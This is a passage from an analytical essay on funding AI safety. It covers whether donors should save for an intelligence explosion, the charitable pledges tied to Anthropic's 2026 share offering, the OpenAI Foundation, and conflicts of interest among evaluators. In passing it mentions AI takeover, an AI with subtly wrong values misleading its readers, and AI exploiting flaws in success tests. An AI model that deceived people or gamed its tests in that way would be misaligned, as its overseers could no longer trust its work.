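A similar calculation with 2025 figures gives a spending rate of roughly 3% to 6%. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million to all causes that year. The range is wide because the article's headline puts the couple's fortune at $20 billion, while its text puts Moskovitz's at $10 billion.

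These figures may also leave out most of Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, guesses that he owned 0.8–2.5% of the company in early 2026. At the May valuation, that would be worth $8–24 billion, or less if new shares have reduced his percentage. His and Tuna's total wealth could therefore be about $10–44 billion. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI in 2026 would be 2–10% of their wealth, or 5–20% of what they intend for AI if that is half of it.

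Even those ranges are too narrow, because some of the $1 billion comes from other donors and some pays for work in later years. On present evidence, Coefficient could be spending less or much more than the 8% a year in Cook's two-stage plan. To find out, outsiders would need to know the current value of Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, how much of their wealth they have set aside for AI, and how much of each grant the recipients will spend this year.

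## Whether to save money until AI can do the research

Cook and Corlouer's model gives no value to money left when AGI arrives, and Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, makes a similar assumption about his own savings. William MacAskill disagrees. He takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which he described to 80,000 Hours in 2025 as a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, and thinks large donors should do most of their giving during it.

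### The case for waiting

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI. They also expect AI to replace human labour, so that a donor could buy research directly. Today, a funder with $100 million for interpretability has to find people to lead, staff and supervise the work. With capable enough AI, the same funder could rent thousands of automated researchers at once.

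The money might also matter more at that point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make important decisions quickly. MacAskill and Davidson would use AI researchers to speed up work on biodefence, information security and interpretability, and to study neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people). They expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to new prices faster than large institutions do.

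MacAskill doesn't recommend giving nothing in the meantime. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, quotes his three categories of giving:

- donations that the donor would have made anyway
- investments that let the donor give more in the coming years
- "spending now in ways that will enable you to give more and more effectively" at the crucial time.

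He says the third category "will often actually look the best".

According to Carol N, who wrote the reply for Manifund, MacAskill estimates in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50%. Starting in August 2026, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% of the remaining money each year, and Carol N's to 10–18%. MacAskill's figure is second-hand and may have changed since the draft.

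For a donor with $20 billion, 5% comes to about $300 million a year, which fits MacAskill's remark that present opportunities are worth perhaps hundreds of millions a year. Carol N's range comes to $1.8–2.9 billion a year, which roughly matches or exceeds what all thirteen funders in Manifund's table together expect to give in 2026. A donor with $1 million is unlikely to run out of present opportunities, and MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

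### Would other donors' money crowd out the savings?

Carol N accepts that investments in AI may do very well but expects other donors' money to grow just as fast, since many of them already own shares in AI companies. In Carol N's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all funding. If the donor instead waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others plan to give later will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be only 1% of the total.

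The example exaggerates how far the donor's share would fall. A gift of $1 billion can be half of a year's funding only in a small field such as AI safety, but the $100 billion a year is new giving to all causes. It is also the top of a range, $37–100 billion, that *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) reports with some doubt. If a tenth of the $100 billion went to AI safety, the donor's share would fall from 50% to about 10%.

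Carol N also assumes that impact depends only on the donor's share of funding, which amounts to assuming logarithmic returns. On that assumption, cheap AI labour gives a saver no advantage, because every other donor can buy it too. With the isoelastic curves described earlier, the value of saving a dollar compared with spending it now is

V = q × G × A^(1−η) / N^η

Here q is the chance that money can still affect the outcome, G is the growth of the donor's savings, A is how many times more research a dollar buys, and N is how many times more all donors spend. The table assumes q is 1 and G and A are both 10.

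| Growth in total spending, N | V with logarithmic returns (η = 1) | V with η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 times, as in Carol N's example | 0.02 | 4.1 |
| 50 times, if a tenth of the new money goes to AI safety | 0.2 | 9.7 |

With logarithmic returns, giving now is better in both cases. With the exponent that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, saving is better unless q is below about a quarter in the first case or a tenth in the second. The formula also leaves out changes in how much is at stake. If research during an intelligence explosion mattered five times as much as research today, saving would be as good as giving now in the second case with logarithmic returns. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish when a field has far more money, and nobody has measured that for AI safety.

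The assumed investment growth is also uncertain. A reader of Manifund's newsletter replied that if such returns were easy to get, everyone in MacAskill's position should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. If Anthropic's valuation rose a hundredfold from its May 2026 level, the company would be worth about $97 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. An intelligence explosion might produce growth on that scale, though perhaps too late to pay for research.

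### Would money still matter?

A commenter on Carol N's post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks that by the time donors spend their savings, humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding. He also objects that investing in AI may bring the danger sooner.

His argument leaves little room for a period in which AI is powerful but the outcome is still open. In the discussion of ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), Jackson Wagner predicted such a period unless AI seizes control within hours or weeks. Donors would then have more money and a better idea of which problems matter, but those problems would be less neglected. Wagner still favoured spending earlier, while the future is easier to change.

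Other participants disagreed about how useful money would be after that. Tristan Cook, co-author of the spending model, guessed it would probably be useless, because he thought the most likely result of AGI was human extinction or loss of power. Caleb Maresca thought capital might become more valuable if AI replaced human labour, while billions of people without jobs or savings would need help. His scenario is a reason to save money for fighting poverty, but not for preventing an AI takeover, because by then a takeover would already have happened or been avoided.

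Carol N traces part of the dispute to MacAskill's belief that improving the future can matter more than preventing extinction. The best way to improve it may become clear only during the intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has less reason to wait.

### Who controls the research?

MacAskill suggests a donor could even "offload" running a foundation to "some aligned AI". Carol N replies that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and would rather spend the money while people still have power.

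This objection is strongest for alignment research, where a donor would need trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. It is weaker when people can easily check the results, as with a formal proof, which a simple program can verify no matter who wrote it. Population ethics is much harder to delegate, because no experiment can show that an argument is correct, and an AI with slightly wrong values could mislead its readers. MacAskill himself accepts some limits. In the abstract of their paper, on Forethought's *Our research* page, he and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems.

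### What AI can do for safety research now

Carol N points out that AI can already do many tasks, so donors can start using it for good before it replaces people completely. It is still unclear how much of safety research it can do. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated safety research that covered ten target failures and included a comparison with ideas from 28 human researchers. The study urged caution about that comparison. The result of any such comparison depends on how much time, computing power and background knowledge each side had. A fixed list of targets also leaves out one of the hardest parts of safety research, noticing a failure that nobody has described yet.

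Evidence about AI research in general is less direct. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which is large but still leaves AI far from replacing the researchers. Safety work may speed up less if its results are harder to check.

The time it takes to check AI-generated results could limit what a donor gets for the money. Suppose one result in 20 is worth using and a senior researcher needs two hours to check each one. Finding a usable result then takes 40 hours on average, or nearly three weeks for someone with 15 hours a week to spare. Cheaper computing would allow more attempts but wouldn't shorten the checking. Before counting on cheap AI labour, a donor should want to know the full cost of a usable result, including computing, failed attempts and human time.

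Some research will also stay slow. If a project takes 12 months and AI can do nine months of the work ten times faster, the project still takes almost four months. David Denkenberger, one of Carol N's readers, gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work well under way before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

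### What early grants make possible

Even a donor who expects excellent AI researchers in 2029 may need organisations that can direct them. Carol N argues that new organisations need calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn the confidence of outsiders, and that grants made now also let donors learn from the results. Forethought reports a similar concern from MacAskill, that expanding philanthropy well may require a series of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up. If a funder needs four rounds of grants to learn how to spend billions, and each takes six months to show results, the funder has to start two years before spending at that scale.

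Credibility is especially slow to build. A legislator who wants advice on an emergency AI law will probably call a group that has given reliable advice for years, and may not listen to a new institute even if it is rich. Groups that act early can also influence which policies people consider. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped popularise the idea of AI as a race between countries, and anyone who now proposes international cooperation has to answer it.

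Early donors can also affect how later donors spend, because new large funders will at first choose mostly among organisations that already exist. Suppose a donor spends $20 million to start ten organisations and only two succeed. If each of the two can later use $100 million a year well, later donors can give them a total of $200 million a year, ten times the original sum. This added capacity matters because new money may arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns.

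These grants belong in MacAskill's third category, which he often prefers to saving. Carol N thinks the first and third categories are "quite similar", because an ordinary grant also gives an organisation experience. That is true of a grant that lets an evaluation group train managers and build secure computing facilities, but less true of a one-off prize for a finished paper. Donors could ask applicants what they would be able to do in 2029 that they can't do now. Donors who plan to spend heavily then could give the answer more weight.

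But spending fast has drawbacks too. MacAskill and Davidson warn that too much money could attract grifters or distort the field. Carol N suggests spending more on elections, among other things, arguing that Americans will spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and that wise leaders would be valuable during an intelligence explosion. We can't tell from that total how much another billion would achieve. Federal law also limits an individual's direct gifts to a candidate to a few thousand dollars, so a large donor would have to spend much of the money in other ways.

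### Preparing to spend quickly

Money saved for an intelligence explosion would be useful only if the donor could turn it into research within months. The donor would need access to the best models, a list of well-defined problems, a way to recognise the right time to spend and the ability to decide quickly. The field has some of these, but mostly on a small scale.

The weakest part of the case for saving is the assumption that donors will have access to the AI they need. If companies keep their best models private, as Resolution expects, a donor might have billions of dollars and no way to use those models for research, or might have to compete for computing power with AI companies that want it for their own research. No public agreement seems to guarantee outside safety groups access to a company's best internal models during such a period. Donors could try to negotiate one now and pay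 for the security that companies would demand.

Some funders already make grants quickly, from BlueDot's small ones to Coefficient Giving's $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, but nobody has yet made thousands of large grants at that speed. Spending $10 billion in a year would take about 5,900 grants, or 16 a day, at $1.7 million each, the average of the grants that Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2025. That would require far more grantmakers or a lot of help from AI. At $160 million each, the size of Resolution's grant, it would take 63 grants, which would require dozens of organisations that could each use that much. A process as slow as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 161-day round would take up 44% of a critical period that lasted a year.

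Problems are easier to prepare in advance. Funders' calls for proposals already describe many research topics, and Anthropic's ten targets show that researchers can name specific failures for AI to work on. But a topic such as "interpretability" is too vague to assign to a thousand AIs doing research. Each problem would also need data, a spending limit and a test of success that an AI can't pass by exploiting a flaw. Funders could pay people to write these specifications this year, try them on current models and fix the ones that produce useless answers.

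The signal to start spending is harder to agree on. Donors could use METR's assessments or the AI Futures Project's milestones, but no large donor appears to have published a rule for when to release savings. A rule based on public models might trigger spending too late if companies use better ones internally, and much of METR's evidence about Anthropic is secret. Donors could reduce the damage from a missed signal by releasing money in stages. For example, a donor could spend a tenth of the fund when AI agents first complete realistic safety projects with little help, and more if independent reviewers find the results useful.

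A saver may also change their mind about giving. MacAskill and Davidson suggest handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution limits how it can spend. This would protect the money if the donor loses interest, but strict rules written in 2026 could stop the foundation from paying for work that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. The constitution could set the purpose and a spending deadline, and let the trustees choose the projects.

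## The new wealth from AI companies

Philanthropic trustees may soon have far more money to allocate. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees had promised to give away shares worth more than $250 billion at prices a few days later. Most of those shares can't be transferred yet, and nobody knows what fraction will go to AI safety.

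Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the offering of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and stood at $87.64 on 23 November. A day later they were below the offer price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The promised gifts are in shares, so their value moves with the price. TechCrunch valued them, excluding the founders' pledge, at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95, so each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion.

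### Three channels with different rules

| Channel | Estimated value | Who decides | What binds the giver | When shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74B at $87.64 | Anthropic | The fund already has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $23B and $53B at $95 | Each employee | The terms of the donation plan | A small part now, most by mid-May 2027 |
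| Founders' pledge | $112B at $83 | Each founder | Nothing in law | Up to 29% of their holdings by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November |

At a common price of $87.64, the three channels are worth about $74 billion, $70 billion and $118 billion. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares are for the public good, and almost half of that depends on a pledge the founders can withdraw.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, or 5% of the company as of 30 June. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition would come when the share price reaches about $124.50.

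The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its assets a year, which on $74 billion would be $3.7 billion, but this fund has no minimum. It also doesn't have to file public tax returns, though Anthropic has promised to report on its activities, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. In exchange, Anthropic gives up an immediate tax deduction. It can claim one only once the shares reach a public charity, as Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains, so it has some reason to pass them on.

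About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch's two estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares probably qualify for the higher rate. Many employees will give through a donor-advised fund, an account whose holder takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Employees can't take the shares back once they are in the fund.

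Lockups, which are agreements not to transfer shares for a set time after an offering, delay most of this money. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead. The main employee lockup ends after 180 days, on 17 May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then.

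The seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to give away 80% of them. The offering documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Their lockup lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings around day 180. That would be about 490 million shares, worth $43 billion at $87.64 each.

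The founders can give away nearly all their shares and still run the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders controls a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that founders keep their place in this arrangement as long as they hold 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. This removes a common reason for founders to keep their shares. It also gives the seven founders great influence over two of the three channels.

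The end of the lockups could reduce the gifts. Up to 3 billion shares become eligible for sale around the 180-day mark, three times as many as the company offered in November. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that only 6% of the company is freely traded, so heavy selling could push the price down just when employees become able to give. But holders may keep most of their shares.

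### What the money is for

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety and interpretability research, inside the company. Anthropic wants its Public Benefit Fund to make other kinds of giving possible and doesn't present it as a source of money for AI safety. The only example it has given is addressing AI's effect on jobs, perhaps by paying the people affected directly. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

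The company's gifts from outside the fund have mostly had similar aims:

- $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on the labour market
- $150 million for Claude Corps, which pays early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI
- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with $500,000 for recipients that include a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme
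- $40 million for Public First Action, the advocacy group that supports AI safeguards

Claude Corps also gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026), so it is partly a way to find users for Anthropic's product. Only the gift to Public First Action, 9% of the total, is closely related to AI safety, and it pays for policy advocacy.

Employees may give very differently from their employer. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former staff have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That is few compared with a workforce of 5,300, but they could include early employees who hold many shares. Even donors close to effective altruism often prefer causes other than AI safety. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected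 much more money for such work. Animal charities also hope for large gifts.

Suppose the employees' shares and the match are worth $70 billion, and donors spend that over ten years. If 5% goes to AI safety, the field gets another $350 million a year. If 30% does, it gets another $2.1 billion a year, which is more than all thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Public information doesn't rule out either percentage.

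### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a fortune of similar size and does not need to wait for anyone's pledge. This nonprofit controls OpenAI, can appoint the company's board, and owns 26% of its shares. People usually value the stake at $130 billion, but The New Indian Express dates that valuation to OpenAI's restructuring a year ago, so it may be well out of date.

The foundation committed $1 billion this year to build up its grantmaking, less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. Manifund estimates that the foundation's AI safety grants in 2026 will total $250 million, about 0.2% of the stake, but this estimate rests on grants the foundation hasn't published. OpenAI plans its own stock market listing next year, which should make it easier for the foundation to sell shares and give more.

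OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold investments across the AI economy and pay returns to the public. The foundation's grants don't depend on this policy proposal.

### Who would assess another billion dollars

Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in 2025 and gave about $140 million, or $47 million each. At that rate, donors who wanted to move another $1 billion a year into AI safety would need

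$1,000 million / $47 million ≈ 21

more investigators. On Hazell's rough estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, the profession would have to grow by 35–70%.

The rate may be too high for new grantmakers, because Coefficient's team was catching up after slow years and may have had help from colleagues. If a new investigator could move only $20 million a year, donors would need 50 investigators. Advising individuals also takes more time per dollar than making grants from a large fund, because an adviser to 100 Anthropic employees has to learn what each of them cares about.

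Making very large grants would take fewer investigators, since seven grants the size of Resolution's would total more than $1 billion. But few organisations could use a grant that large. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press in a report published by KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has already started to prepare. It spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One was a shortage of phones, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for them. AI safety groups could do the same exercise, though most would find that they lack supervisors, and training supervisors takes much longer than getting more phones.

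### Money that waits in accounts

American law doesn't require a donor-advised fund to pay out anything in a given year. An employee could take the tax deduction in 2027 and leave the money in the fund for decades.

Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which provides such accounts to Anthropic's staff, expects the opposite. He told the Associated Press that people who work in AI give early because they can already see its effects, though he has a commercial reason to think so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier technology millionaires. But he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

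Delay is riskiest when timelines are short. In the earlier model of lead times, a median of three years gives an 11% chance that transformative AI arrives before the 180-day lockup ends and a 21% chance that it arrives before the founders' lockup ends. An employee who gives shares in May 2027 and takes two more years to recommend grants has a 44% chance of being too late. With a median of 15 years, that chance is 11%.

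Some donors will wait because they agree with MacAskill about saving for an intelligence explosion. An early conversation with an adviser would probably help those who simply never get round to giving. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than those with Anthropic employees, who can expect fundraisers to approach them as soon as their wealth is known. An employee could also set a personal rule before the shares unlock, such as recommending grants worth a third of the account each year.

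### Will these donors fund Anthropic's critics?

A charity that expects gifts of Anthropic shares has a reason to want the company to do well. If a strict safety law cut the share price by 20%, the $156 billion that TechCrunch reported would shrink by about $31 billion. A group that had campaigned for the law would have reduced the money available to its own cause, even if no donor complained.

Critics also fear that loyalty to Anthropic will lead its employees to fund technical research that assumes companies keep building stronger models, and to avoid protest groups and evaluators that might embarrass the company. Personal contacts could have the same effect even if donors don't intend it. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, told The New Indian Express that the charities best placed to benefit are those that already know the newly wealthy. In AI safety, those are often groups that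 work with Anthropic. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warned that charities tend to change their programmes to suit the available money. A group that did this would not be turned down, because it wouldn't propose projects that donors didn't want.

*Have we already lost?* says that most of the field's talent is at Anthropic. If most of the field's money also came from there, few people would be in a position to say that the company was making a serious mistake.

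*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a conflict of this kind at SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. According to the essay, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises on the ratings. The essay acknowledges that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply lenient, but points out that a similar arrangement in drug research would require public disclosure. Its author is little known and the details deserve checking, but disclosure would be easy for SaferAI either way.

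In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early Anthropic investor responds to the charge of profiting from the danger by defending a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. The investor argues that Anthropic would have found backers anyway, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. The investor concedes that the criticism is fair if people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, since the worried investors might have made a difference if they had all declined to invest.

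Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. But the money available for their grants may still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. A company that only wanted friendly watchdogs would have little reason to fund that campaign. But Anthropic had already proposed these policies itself, along with tighter controls on chip exports, so the gift is weak evidence that its donors would support a group trying to stop its next model.

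The same gift shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Public First Action can't use the money to influence the election of any candidate, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed this at first. It also found that major newspapers assumed Anthropic was paying for election campaigns. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, similarly complains that the Public Benefit Fund lets Anthropic win public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, would rather Anthropic gave its shares directly to the public, which would remove the company's discretion but also any chance that the fund pays for safety.

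Disclosure lets readers discount a biased rating but doesn't make the evaluator more willing to criticize. A donor could do more by paying for several years at once, so that a harsh report doesn't threaten next year's salaries, or by giving to a pooled fund whose managers have no stake in AI companies. Evaluators could also cap the share of their budget that comes from people with a stake in a company they assess. With a 20% cap, a group with a budget of $10 million could accept $2 million from such donors and would need $8 million from elsewhere. That would be hard to raise, because money from Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn would arguably count towards the cap too.

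### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has relied on a sudden fortune once before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, and people left secure jobs to start organisations because they expected a lot of funding. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, some promised grants never arrived, and grantees who had been paid worried that FTX's creditors would ask for the money back. Afterwards, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of funding as before the fund opened. There seems to be no good count of how many careers this damaged.

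Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for a fraud that outsiders had little chance of seeing coming. Anthropic, by contrast, sells a product, publishes accounts and has a share price that anyone can look up. Its Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares. More than 2,000 employees will also decide separately on their own gifts, so one person's disgrace wouldn't end them all. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some staff have had money to give since early this year, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

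The money still depends on the price of one volatile stock. Anthropic's shares lost more than a quarter of their opening price in four trading days. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, although it reports a profit of $2.46 billion excluding share-based pay and donated stock. An AI crash would also hit several funders at once, since Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, the Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation all have money in AI companies. Shorb said that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, but having several funders offers less protection when they all hold the same kind of shares.

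For an organisation, the main danger is spending the money before it arrives. Suppose a research group has $6 million at the start of December 2026 and spends $4 million a year. If it then doubles its spending because it expects gifts from Anthropic employees, it will run out of money at the end of August 2027, three and a half months after the employee lockup ends. Donors who took six months after the lockup to choose their grants would be too late to save it. The group could plan its new projects and look for supervisors now, but wait to sign contracts until the money arrives. Anyone thinking of leaving a steady job to join the group should ask how many months of salary it could pay without new gifts.
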